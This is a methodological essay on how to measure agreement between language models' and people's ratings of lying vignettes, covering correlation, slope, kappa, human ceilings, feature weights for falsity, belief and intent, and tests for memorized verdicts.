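| Story | Human mean | Model mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | 6.5 | 7 | +0.5 |
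| Accidental truth | 5.0 | 6 | +1.0 |
| Misleading statement | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Honest mistake | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

### Five measures

| Measure | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do the model's ratings rise and fall with people's? | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute difference | How far apart are the two ratings of a typical story? | 0.875 points |
| Slope | How much does the model's rating rise when the human mean rises by one point? | 1.3 points |
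| Agreement on verdicts | Do the two sides give the same yes-or-no answer, counting means above 4 as "lie"? | 4 of 4 stories |
| Similarity of distributions | Do the model's answers to one story vary as people's do? | Needs individual answers |

The first step in calculating the correlation is to subtract the human average (4.125) from each human mean and the model's average (4) from each model mean. Multiplying the two differences for each story and adding the four products gives 18. The squared differences add up to 13.69 for people and 26 for the model. Dividing 18 by the square root of 13.69 × 26 gives a correlation of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

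The correlation doesn't depend on how high the ratings are or how widely they spread. A model that rated every story half a point below people would still have a correlation of 1 with them. The mean absolute difference would be 0.5, because it averages the sizes of the gaps. Averaging the gaps with their signs gives −0.125 here, so the model is neither much stricter nor much more lenient than people overall.

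The slope is 18 divided by 13.69, or about 1.3. A slope of 1 means the model spaces the stories as people do, and a higher slope means it exaggerates the differences. This model puts the stories in the right order and reaches the right verdicts, but it rates the accidental truth too high and the misleading statement too low.

An individual reader may exaggerate too. If every reader rates every story, the readers' slopes against the group mean average exactly 1, with some above and some below. Researchers can check how many readers have a slope at least as steep as the model's. When there are few readers, random error in the human means lowers the model's slope, so the model may exaggerate more than its slope suggests.

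### High correlations with large gaps

The study of moral ratings led by Matthew Grizzard and described by Ohio State University found a similar pattern, with high correlations but clear gaps in 52 of 60 situations. The two models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated bad actions as worse and good actions as better than people did, which would make the slope steeper. They also rated neutral actions as better than people did, an upward shift that the slope alone would not show.

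One of the models used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This may be partly because an average over many people can fall on almost any decimal, while a single prediction is often a round number. Even so, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently. The participants judged morality, so the gaps could be larger or smaller for lie ratings.

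*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the average ratings for individual scenarios, which lets readers calculate the other measures. The paper responds to an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 on 464 moral scenarios. For the first nine scenarios in the paper's alphabetical list, in their original wording, GPT-4o-mini's mean ratings correlate with people's at 0.99. But the slope is about 1.4 and the average gap is 1.1 points, because the model's mean is more extreme than the human mean in all nine.

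Newer models don't always exaggerate. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4's ratings of clinical communication correlated with the human average at 0.759. The coefficient of absolute agreement, which drops when two raters differ in the level or spacing of their ratings, was almost as high at 0.746. GPT-5.4 therefore used the scale much as people did, although its ordering was less accurate than the correlations above might suggest. Rating communication skills is a different task from rating lies, so researchers studying lies still have to check the slope.

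### Agreement on verdicts

For yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure is the percentage of stories on which the model and the majority of readers agree. This percentage can be high by chance if both call most of the stories lies. If each calls 80% of the stories lies, they would agree on 68% of them even if their answers were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If they agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.34.

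The two measures can differ just as much in real results. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), Claude 2.1 and a Llama model each gave the same rating as people 79% of the time, while kappa between people and the models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. Weighted kappa suits ratings on a scale because it gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that correlations tended to be slightly higher than weighted kappa, since they don't require the scores to match. A kappa from one study therefore can't be compared with a correlation from another.

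A model and a person can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons for 500 moral cases. Models often agreed with the human majority, but even then they weighed considerations such as harm and promise-keeping differently than people did.

### Comparing whole distributions

A model can come close to the average human rating and still disagree with most readers. Of the Indonesian readers who judged Coleman and Kay's nurse, 54 said she lied, 38 said she didn't and 10 couldn't say. A model that answered "I can't say" on every run would score 4, only 0.59 points from the human mean, but match the verdict of 10 readers. A model that always gave the "very sure she lied" rating would match the verdict of 54 readers but miss the mean by 2.41 points.

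With yes-or-no answers, researchers can subtract the model's share of "yes" from the human share. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* for 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online advice forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They ran each of ten models on each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts. The GPT models came closest to people, with an average gap of 25 percentage points. The gap was small when people largely agreed but reached about 34 points when they were almost evenly split.

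Part of that increase follows from the correct-answer effect. If a model always gives the majority's answer, the gap is 5 points when 95% of people agree and nearly 50 when they are almost evenly split. The gap can therefore grow even if the model doesn't pick the wrong side more often. The models also read reworded dilemmas, while the human verdicts were replies to the original posts, so details lost in the rewording could account for some of the difference.

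Newer models can also lack variety. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that leading models choosing between transplant patients showed little of the indecision that people express.

For a seven-point scale, a useful measure is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. If half the readers choose 3, half choose 7 and the model always chooses 5, the means are identical, but the ratings would have to move 2 points. Researchers should calculate this for each story separately, because pooling the stories instead tests whether the model uses the scale as people do. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor* made the pooled comparison for words from Singapore English. GPT-4's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of up to 0.78 with people's, but the two distributions still differed significantly.

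### The human ceiling

Ratings from a sample of readers only estimate how people in general would rate a story. Even a model whose ratings matched the true averages exactly would therefore not reach a correlation of 1 with the sample's averages. The human ceiling is the highest correlation such a model could be expected to reach.

To estimate the ceiling, researchers randomly split the readers in half, average each story's ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of abstract concepts, repeated this 1,000 times because a single split can produce an unusually high or low correlation. If each person read only one story, as in Turri and Turri's experiments, researchers can split each story's readers separately.

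Each half has only half the readers, so its averages are less reliable than the full sample's. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by turning a correlation of r between the halves into 2r / (1 + r). The square root of the corrected figure is the correlation that a model whose ratings matched the true averages would reach. If the halves correlate at 0.80, the corrected figure is 0.89 and its square root is 0.94.

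Published studies differ in which of these three figures they call the ceiling. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) uses the correlation between the halves, *The Grounding Gap* uses the corrected figure, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root. In the example, a model with a correlation of 0.91 would be above the first two ceilings and below the third. The square root is the right limit when a model is compared with the full sample's averages. A report should state which figure it uses.

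The ceiling helps separate a model's errors from noise in the human data. *Visual Affect Analysis* compared models' predictions of how images make people feel with human ratings. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached at least 98% of the ceiling for joy and sadness but only 56% to 68% for arousal, meaning how stirred up people felt. People's arousal ratings were less consistent, and in one set of images the two halves correlated at only 0.69. But the ceiling already accounts for this inconsistency, so the model's low score is mostly due to its own error.

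If a study publishes only means, standard deviations and numbers of readers, researchers can still estimate the reliability. They take the variance of the story means, subtract the part due to having a limited number of readers (the average squared standard deviation divided by the number of readers), and divide the result by the original variance. For example, if the story means have a variance of 1 and readers' ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of 2, the reliability would be 0.80 with 20 readers and 0.98 with 185, the number who rated the misleading statements in Wiegmann and colleagues' study.

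The ceiling can be high even when readers don't agree closely with one another. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples from language learners. Their average ratings had a reliability of about 0.98, but a single rater typically correlated with the average at about 0.6, and two raters correlated with each other at only 0.39. A model could therefore agree with the average better than most people do and still be well below the ceiling.

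*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both benchmarks, the typical individual and the ceiling. For the first, the researchers correlated each reader's ratings with the average of the other readers. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) instead uses the correlation between pairs of its 16 experts, which averaged only 0.158. The model's correlation with the experts' average was much higher, but comparing the two is misleading because an average contains less noise than one person's ratings and is therefore easier to correlate with.

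### Comparing only eight or nine stories

Adding readers makes each story's average rating more precise, but it doesn't make up for having too few stories. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a correlation, calculated with Fisher's standard formula.

| Observed correlation | With 8 stories | With 50 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| 0.70 | −0.01 to 0.94 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

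With eight stories, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very close one. The formula for the intervals also assumes that the stories are a random sample of all the stories the researcher cares about. Researchers write stories to fill particular categories, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with people's moral judgments of deception across nine stories, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.99. Gemini Pro's correlation was 0.82, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.96. The nine stories were versions of only three scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

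With so few stories, it is best to publish the human and model means for every story, so that readers can see where the two differ. Recalculating the correlation with each story left out in turn shows whether the result depends on one unusual story.

### Clear-cut and borderline stories

Clear-cut stories raise the correlation because their ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose a model gives Moe's ordinary lie about the cake a 7, John's plain truth about the golf ball a 1 and the other six of Coleman and Kay's stories a 4. Although it doesn't distinguish between the six borderline stories, its ratings correlate with the Indonesian means at 0.79, and the average gap is 0.89 points. On the borderline stories alone, the average gap rises to 1.13 points, and the correlation can't be calculated because the model's ratings don't vary.

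The nine moral scenarios from Schröder and colleagues show the same effect in real data. Five describe acts that people consider clearly bad, and the other four describe clearly good ones. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human ratings is 0.99 across all nine scenarios, but falls to about 0.5 among the bad acts and 0.4 among the good ones. These groups are too small for precise estimates, but most of the overall correlation evidently comes from the model distinguishing good acts from bad ones.

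Including many disputed cases can make a model look good for a different reason. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet's and people's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Items | People with one another | Majority of people with the model's majority answer |
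|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous human answers (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Least human agreement (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all the items, the model seems to agree with the human majority slightly better than people agree with one another. But it still made errors on the items where every person gave the same answer, scoring 0.83. The human score on those items is 1.00 by definition, since they were selected for unanimity. On the most disputed items, people hardly agree at all, so the model can easily exceed the level of human agreement. Elangovan and colleagues showed with simulated data that even random answers can appear to do well when enough items are disputed.

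Current models can also disagree with large human majorities. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models and people chose between courses of action. When at least 80% but fewer than 90% of the human annotators agreed, even the strongest models matched the majority only about 80% to 85% of the time.

A study of lie ratings should therefore report clear-cut and borderline stories separately, and fix the boundary before anyone looks at the model's ratings. One reasonable rule is to call a story borderline if between 20% and 80% of readers say the speaker lied. By this rule, the accidental truths told by Jacob (78%) and Karen (67%) are borderline, while Jacob's honest mistake (8%) and Karen's ordinary lie (95%) are clear-cut. In a small sample, a story can fall on the wrong side of the boundary by chance, so it is safer to sort the stories using half of the readers'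 ratings and compare the model's ratings with the other half.

For each group, the report should give the number of stories, the average gap between human and model ratings, and the average gap between the share of readers and the share of model runs that answered "lied". The correlation is less useful for borderline stories because their mean ratings are close together, so a model can have a low correlation even if it is within a point of the human mean on every story. If the report includes the correlation, it should also give the human ceiling for the same stories, which will usually be lower than the ceiling for the full set.

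## Estimating the weight of falsity, belief and intent

Measures of agreement show how far apart two sets of ratings are, but not why. One rater may give more weight than the other to whether the statement was false, or give little weight to what the speaker wanted. Researchers can distinguish these cases by estimating the weight of each feature, such as falsity. They take the mean rating of the stories that have the feature and subtract the mean rating of the stories that lack it.

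### From eight ratings to three weights

Suppose a model starts every story at 1, the lowest rating, and adds 3 points if the statement is false, 2 if the speaker believes it is false and 1 if the speaker intends to deceive. It would rate Coleman and Kay's eight stories as follows.

| Story | False (+3) | Believed false (+2) | Intent (+1) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moe | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
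| 2. John | No | No | No | 1 |
| 3. Pigfat | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| 4. Katerina | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 5. Schmallowitz | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| 6. Mary | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 7. Nurse Braine | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| 8. Superfan | No | Yes | No | 3 |

The four stories with false statements have ratings of 7, 5, 6 and 4, which average 5.5. The other four average 2.5, so the weight of falsity is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. The same subtraction gives 5 − 3 = 2 for believed falsity and 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 for intent.

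The method recovers the right numbers because the stories are balanced. Two of the four false statements and two of the four true ones come from speakers who believe them false, so belief raises both averages equally. If a researcher left out the stories about Pigfat and the nurse, the weight of falsity would come out as 4, because the speakers of all the remaining false statements believe them false. Linear regression avoids this error by finding the starting value and three weights that together best predict the ratings, so it would still give 3, 2 and 1 without those two stories.

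The same subtraction works on real data, such as Adha's Indonesian results. False statements averaged 5.45 and true ones 2.34, so falsity has a weight of 3.1. Intent has a weight of 1.4 and believed falsity 0.7. Adha reported the same order, but the weights also show that falsity counted more than twice as much as intent and about four times as much as the speaker's belief.

Exact weights for the English-speaking readers require all eight means from the 1981 article, but a few scores are enough to compare them. The difference between two features' weights is the average of the score differences in Coleman and Kay's two comparisons of those features. To compare belief with intent, they set Superfan against Mary and Schmallowitz against Pigfat. Superfan scored 4.61 and Mary 3.48, a difference of 1.13, and Schmallowitz also scored above Pigfat, so belief outweighs intent by more than half a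 point. By the same reasoning, belief outweighs falsity by more than 1 point and intent outweighs falsity by at least a quarter of a point.

The order of the stories and the known scores also imply that the English weight of falsity is below 1.4, less than half the Indonesian figure. A model with a weight of 3 would therefore overweight falsity relative to the Californian readers but roughly match the Indonesian ones.

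### When features interact

A feature's weight is its average effect across different kinds of story. This average hides interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. The table shows two invented raters. The first calls a statement a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive. The second starts with a rating of 1 and adds 3 points for each of these features that is present.

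| Story | Rater with a definition | Rater who adds points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moe | 7 | 7 |
| 2. John | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Pigfat | 1 | 4 |
| 4. Katerina | 7 | 7 |
| 5. Schmallowitz | 1 | 4 |
| 6. Mary | 1 | 4 |
| 7. Nurse Braine | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Superfan | 1 | 4 |

The rater with a definition and the rater who adds points both have a weight of 0 for falsity, 3 for believed falsity and 3 for intent, yet they disagree about half the stories. Researchers can tell them apart by calculating the weight of believed falsity separately for stories with and without intent. For the rater with a definition, the weight is 6 with intent and 0 without it. For the rater who adds points, it is 3 in both cases. This comparison is the most direct test of whether a model treats lying as all or nothing or as a matter of degree.

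The Indonesian ratings also show an interaction between falsity and belief. The speaker's belief that the statement was false added 1.25 points when it was false but only 0.22 when it was true. Many readers may have considered the speaker's belief only once they knew the statement was wrong. But the interaction could also come from the adaptation, because the two true statements that the speaker believes false are Katerina's and Superfan's, and the Indonesian versions of both stories left out details that make the speaker's belief clear.

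The limits of the 1–7 scale can also create an interaction. If a model already rates a false statement 6 when the speaker believes it is false, adding intent can raise the rating by only 1 point, however heavily the model weights intent. Researchers should check how many of the ratings involved are 1 or 7 before interpreting such an interaction.

### How many stories a weight needs

Because each combination of features appears in only one story, the estimated weights also reflect anything peculiar to that story's plot. Plot can affect scores a lot. The hotel manager's misleading statement scored more than 3 points higher than Tom's, although both had the same basic features.

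If differences in plot shift ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, a weight calculated from eight unrelated stories has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, even with thousands of raters per story. Using eight stories for each combination of falsity, belief and intent, or 64 in all, would reduce the margin to about 0.5 points. Under this assumption, Coleman and Kay's eight stories are too few to settle whether intent outweighs falsity.

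Using the same plot in several versions is more efficient, because the plot's peculiarities affect every version and largely cancel out when ratings are subtracted. In Priya's bicycle story, the weight of falsity is the average of two differences in ratings, the ordinary lie minus the accidental truth and the honest mistake minus the plain truth. Priya's belief and her intent to deceive change together, so the story gives only their combined weight. Estimating separate weights requires other plots, such as polite compliments and misleading statements.

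The studies of Jacob and Karen provide some human figures of this kind. On the seven-point scale, Jacob's accidental truth scored 3.06 points higher than his honest mistake. If the effects simply add up, belief and intent together outweigh falsity by that amount for American adults. In the Karen study, falsity alone added an estimated 28 percentage points with the plain answer options. A model would count as giving falsity too much weight only if it gave falsity more weight than people do in studies like these.

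### Comparing a model's weights with people's

A model that uses more of the scale than people do will have larger weights for every feature. If its ratings lie 50% further from the midpoint than people's, each weight will be 50% larger, even though the weights are in the same proportions. Dividing each weight by the sum of the three removes this difference. The table shows the results for the invented model from the first table and for the Indonesian readers.

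| Feature | Model: weight | Model: share | Indonesian readers: weight | Indonesian readers: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | 3.0 | 50% | 3.1 | 59% |
| Believed falsity | 2.0 | 33% | 0.7 | 14% |
| Intent | 1.0 | 17% | 1.4 | 27% |

Shares can mislead if they are reported without the original weights. If a model's weight for intent were zero and its other weights matched people's, its share for falsity would be larger than theirs, even though its weight for falsity was the same. Shares also stop making sense when a weight is negative.

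Each weight needs a confidence interval, and so does the difference between the model's weight and people's. Suppose that, over ten plots, falsity raises the model's ratings by 2.0 points on average and people's by 1.2, a difference of 0.8. If the standard deviation of this difference across plots is 1, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5, so the extra weight the model gives falsity could be negligible or larger than the entire weight people give it. More runs of the same ten plots would narrow this interval very little, whereas using forty plots would narrow it to about 0.5 to 1.1.

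For more complicated designs, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw plots at random from their set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and then recalculate the weights. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Whenever they draw a plot, they have to include all its versions, or the matching is lost. If the human sample is small, they should draw readers at random too.

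### Whether models keep belief apart from fact

A small weight can mean that a feature has little influence on a model's ratings even when the model detects it, or that the model failed to detect it. Most of the evidence that models might give falsity too much weight concerns whether they detect that someone believes something untrue.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested this in 15 models in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). A later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the subject of Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24. The researchers collected 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine, half of them facts and half facts altered to make them false. From these they built 13,000 questions. In some, the user stated a belief and asked whether they held it, as in "I believe that humans only use 10% of our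 brain. Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, because the question is only about what the user believes.

GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Dolan, the models tended to correct the user instead of confirming what the user believed.

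The models did much better when the belief belonged to someone else, such as "James" or "Mary". In Suzgun and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell only from about 99% to about 87%. In the journal version, the newer models recognized 95% of other people's false beliefs but 62.6% of the user's own.

This matters for lie ratings because Priya has a false belief in both of the informative versions of her story. In the honest mistake, she thinks her working brakes are broken, and in the accidental truth, she thinks her broken brakes are fine. A model that assumes she knows the real state of the brakes will classify the honest mistake as an ordinary lie and the accidental truth as a plain truth. Its ratings will therefore look like those of a model that gives weight only to falsity.

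The table shows how large this effect could be. The invented model has a true weight of 1 for falsity and 4 for belief and intent together, so it should rate the honest mistake 2 and the accidental truth 5. The error rates come from the two versions of the study.

| How often the model misses the false belief | Honest mistake | Accidental truth | Apparent weight of falsity | Apparent weight of belief and intent |
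|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% (newer models, other people's beliefs) | 2.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 13% (GPT-4o, other people's beliefs) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 37% (newer models, the user's beliefs) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Lying vignettes are normally about other people, so the effect should be modest for newer models. It could be much larger in stories told in the first person, such as "I told my cousin the brakes were broken. Did I lie?" Anyone studying how a chatbot would answer its users should test first-person stories separately.

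Even the modest figures may be too pessimistic for vignettes. The false sentences in the study contradict things a model learned in training, which gives it something to correct. A model has no prior knowledge of Priya's brakes that could conflict with what the narrator says she thinks. The study's belief questions also asked only whether a person held a belief and involved no deception, so we can't tell from them how much weight a model would give a belief it had recognized.

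A more traditional test also gives contrary evidence. In the test, someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, asked where the first person would look on returning. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model answered almost perfectly, including on new stories written for the study. When the researchers altered the stories, for example by making the containers transparent, the GPT models did badly. But the 757 people who tried the altered stories also failed on half of the alterations, so the errors don't clearly separate models from humans.

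Strachan and colleagues suggest that the task may even be easier for a model, because people have to set aside their own view of where the object is and a model may have no such view. This would fit the results for "James" and "Mary". It wouldn't explain models' trouble with users' beliefs, which Dolan attributes to training that rewards factual accuracy.

A researcher can check whether the model has missed Priya's belief by asking it, in a separate conversation, whether she thinks her brakes are broken. The question should be as plain as possible, since changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. If the model answers correctly every time and still rates the honest mistake as a lie, a missed belief is no longer a good explanation, and the model probably does give weight to falsity.

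### When the story doesn't state the belief

The other evidence on falsity comes from research on lie detection. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, participants wrote arguments for a statement they were given and reported whether they believed the statement. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. In two of the three collections, participants reported their belief both before and after writing, in case writing the argument had persuaded them.

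The texts can therefore include the same combinations as Priya's story. Someone who argues for a true statement they doubt is being deceptive, and someone who sincerely defends a false one is making an honest mistake. Models did little better than chance at telling deceptive texts from honest ones. They called most texts honest, and this was also true of larger models. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models instead called too many texts deceptive. In their explanations, they treated factual correctness and the expression of personal opinions as signs of honesty.

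This is weak evidence about the weights of falsity, belief and intent. The usual linguistic cues to deception had almost no relationship with whether a text was deceptive, so the models had little besides accuracy on which to base their verdicts. A model's explanation of its verdict also may not describe how it reached that verdict.

The study suggests that a vignette test could usefully include some runs that omit the sentence stating the speaker's belief. If falsity has a large weight only in those runs, the model is using it to infer a belief that the story doesn't state. If the weight stays large when the story states the belief, the model is treating falsity as part of what makes a lie. Human readers should rate the shortened stories as well, because they too may assume that someone who says something false knows it is false.

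The most direct evidence suggests that language models do not give falsity too much weight. In the six-language comparison by Shurakov and his co-authors, GPT-4 called misleading statements lies more often than people did. But the result covers only misleading statements, so we can't tell from it how GPT-4 would rate honest mistakes. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

### Intent in white lies

For intent, too, the available studies mainly show whether models notice it. *TactfulToM* uses 100 conversations in which somebody tells a white lie. In one, Pearl invites her friends to a new Italian restaurant. Jamey finds such places too expensive and says so in a part of the conversation that Pearl misses, but he tells her he has to work that weekend. The model then answers questions about whether his statement to her was true and why he made it.

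The table compares people with two of the better models, which reasoned step by step before answering. The models' overall scores on the first question combine the published results for three levels of difficulty. The ranges in the last row come from three ways of scoring written answers.

| Question | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the statement true? | 92% | 71% | 58% |
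| Why did the speaker say it? (choosing from a list) | 95% | 54% | 75% |
| Why did the speaker say it? (own words) | Not tested | 17–27% | 26–36% |

The human scores are rough because they come from twelve people who each saw some of only 15 conversations. The percentages match 35 and 36 correct answers out of 38. People also answered the first question with yes or no, while the models chose from a list. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps this large.

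The models had trouble mainly with particular kinds of white lie. When someone lied to build up another person's confidence, GPT-4o chose the right motive 81% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 94%. For excuses like Jamey's, GPT-4o was right 25% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 50%. One of the wrong answer options for Jamey was that he really did have to work. Such excuses are also the lies most like Priya's, since she too is making an excuse to avoid saying no.

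If a model misses an intent that the story only implies, the estimated weight of intent shrinks in proportion. A model that would add 2 points for intent but notices it in only 75% of the stories that have it will appear to add 1.5, and one that notices it in 54% will appear to add about 1.1. The scores for choosing a motive can't be used directly as these percentages, because a model could recognize the intent to deceive and still choose the wrong motive. For example, Jamey intends to make Pearl think he is working, but his motive is to turn her down without making her feel bad. The benchmark has no separate question about intent. It also lacks a question about whether Jamey lied and honest versions of the conversations, both of which are needed to calculate a weight.

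The format probably also made the task harder. Conversations average about 33 turns, and characters come and go, so the model has to work out who heard what. *TactfulToM* adapted its questions about truth and motive from an older psychological test called the strange stories, in which the test-taker reads short stories and explains why a character spoke as they did. When Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 that test, it scored significantly higher than people, and it also did better than people at recognizing irony and understanding hints. A lying vignette is more like a strange story than a long conversation, so a low score on *TactfulToM* is weak evidence that a model will overlook a speaker's aim in a vignette.

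All of these models are several generations old. GPT-4 took the strange stories test in April 2023, and the newest models in *TactfulToM* date from early 2025. Wu and Dreher's 2026 study of physicians' motives suggests that a different problem may persist, since its models often gave motives the highest possible rating. If a model did the same with deceptive intent, the estimated weight of intent would depend mostly on the scale's upper limit.

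### Faux pas and the reluctance to commit

GPT-4 did worse than people on only one test in Strachan and colleagues' study, and the reason matters for interpreting low ratings. The test was about faux pas, remarks that hurt somebody because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and tells her that the curtains are horrible and that she should replace them. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't say, when the expected answer was no. It said that she did know in only 2 of 349 responses.

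The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might generate several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might reach the right conclusion but be too cautious to commit to it. They then asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. It answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation.

Since "didn't know" was always the right answer, a model could also have succeeded by giving it every time. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. When the story gave no hint, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. The Llama 2 model, which had beaten people on the original test, gave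 much the same answers when the remark suggested knowledge as when it suggested nothing, so its high score had probably come from a tendency to assume ignorance.

Faux pas involve no intent to deceive, so the results don't measure how much intent counts towards a lie. But they do show how cautious answers could make its weight look too small. Suppose a model would rate stories with an implied intent to deceive at 6 and matching stories without it at 2, but answers "I can't say" half the time in each case. Coleman and Kay's method scores that answer as 4. The averages become 5 and 3, so the estimated weight of intent falls from 4 to 2, even though the model's judgment of what counts as a lie hasn't changed.

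The main question should still use the wording that the human readers saw. The rewording belongs in a follow-up question, such as "Is it more likely that Priya wanted Leo to think she needed the bicycle, or that she didn't?" If the model's answer is that she probably did, but it gives her remark a middling rating, the researcher can rerun the story with Priya's aim stated outright. A sharp rise in the rating would show that caution about her aim had kept it low. If the rating stays in the middle, the model probably treats misleading someone as only partly a lie, which is also how many people rate remarks like hers.

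## Testing for memorized verdicts

A model could reproduce Coleman and Kay's ranking of the features without weighing any of them. If its ratings of their stories match people's, researchers still have to find out whether it recalled the verdicts or worked them out from the facts.

A model can't recall everything it was trained on. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel points out that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion adjustable numbers but learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 214 tokens per number, so the model has to learn general patterns. But it could still memorize particular passages, such as a description of a famous experiment, which may appear many times in the training text.

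### The text, the result and the rule

The table shows three things a model might recall about a lying vignette and how each would affect its ratings.

| What the model recalls | Example | Ratings of the published story | Ratings of new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's text | The wording of Moe's denial about the cake | May stay the same when a fact changes | Not affected |
| The published human result | 78% of readers said Jacob lied | Close to people's | Probably further from people's |
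| The textbook rule | Misleading someone is not lying | Close to people's only where people follow the rule | Same pattern as for published stories |

When a researcher changes the facts of a story, a model that has memorized the original text can still answer based on the original facts, even if that text doesn't supply a verdict.

A model may also recall the wrong result, since the published verdicts on Jacob depend on the answer options. A model that recalled only Turri and Turri's conclusion, that Jacob tried to lie and failed, might deny that he lied even when asked a plain yes-or-no question. Running the story with both sets of options can help detect this, because people's answers change with the options and a recalled conclusion may not.

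The textbook rule is the hardest to detect because a model can apply it to a story it has never seen, so the rule shows up only as a difference from human ratings. A model that followed it would rate the hotel manager's remark about his one car near 1, while people gave it 6.51. That rating wouldn't strictly be a memorized verdict, since the model would be working from the story's facts, but it would be using the philosophers' concept of lying instead of the everyday one.

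### Completing the text and naming the study

The quickest test is to give the model the opening of a published story and ask it to continue word for word. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a definition under which a model has memorized a passage if a shorter prompt can make it reproduce the passage. The researcher should also try unpublished stories in the same style, because a model can guess parts of a predictable sentence. If the model reproduces much more of Coleman and Kay's wording than of the unpublished stories, it has almost certainly seen their text. Its agreement with people on those stories may then come from memorized verdicts, though it may still have worked the verdicts out.

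A model's failure to continue the story is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the verdict, because it could have learned the verdict from an article that summarizes the story. A web search for the story isn't conclusive either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared web searches with tests of models' behaviour on exam questions. For science and technology, the share of questions with signs of memorization was about 38 percentage points higher in the behavioural tests than in the searches.

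A model can also forget a text it was trained on. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters almost completely forgot test questions that the researchers had added in small amounts to its training text. Larger models may retain more.

The closest evidence on how much research material models have memorized comes from psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires. The models accurately recalled questions, could score the answers and could adjust their own answers to reach a target score. These questionnaires are popular in AI research, so models may have memorized them more thoroughly than eight stories from a linguistics journal.

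The next test is to show the model the whole story in a separate conversation and ask which study it comes from and what people answered. A correct reply shows that the model could have used the published result when it rated the story, but doesn't show that it did. If the model can't name the study, it may still associate the story with a verdict.

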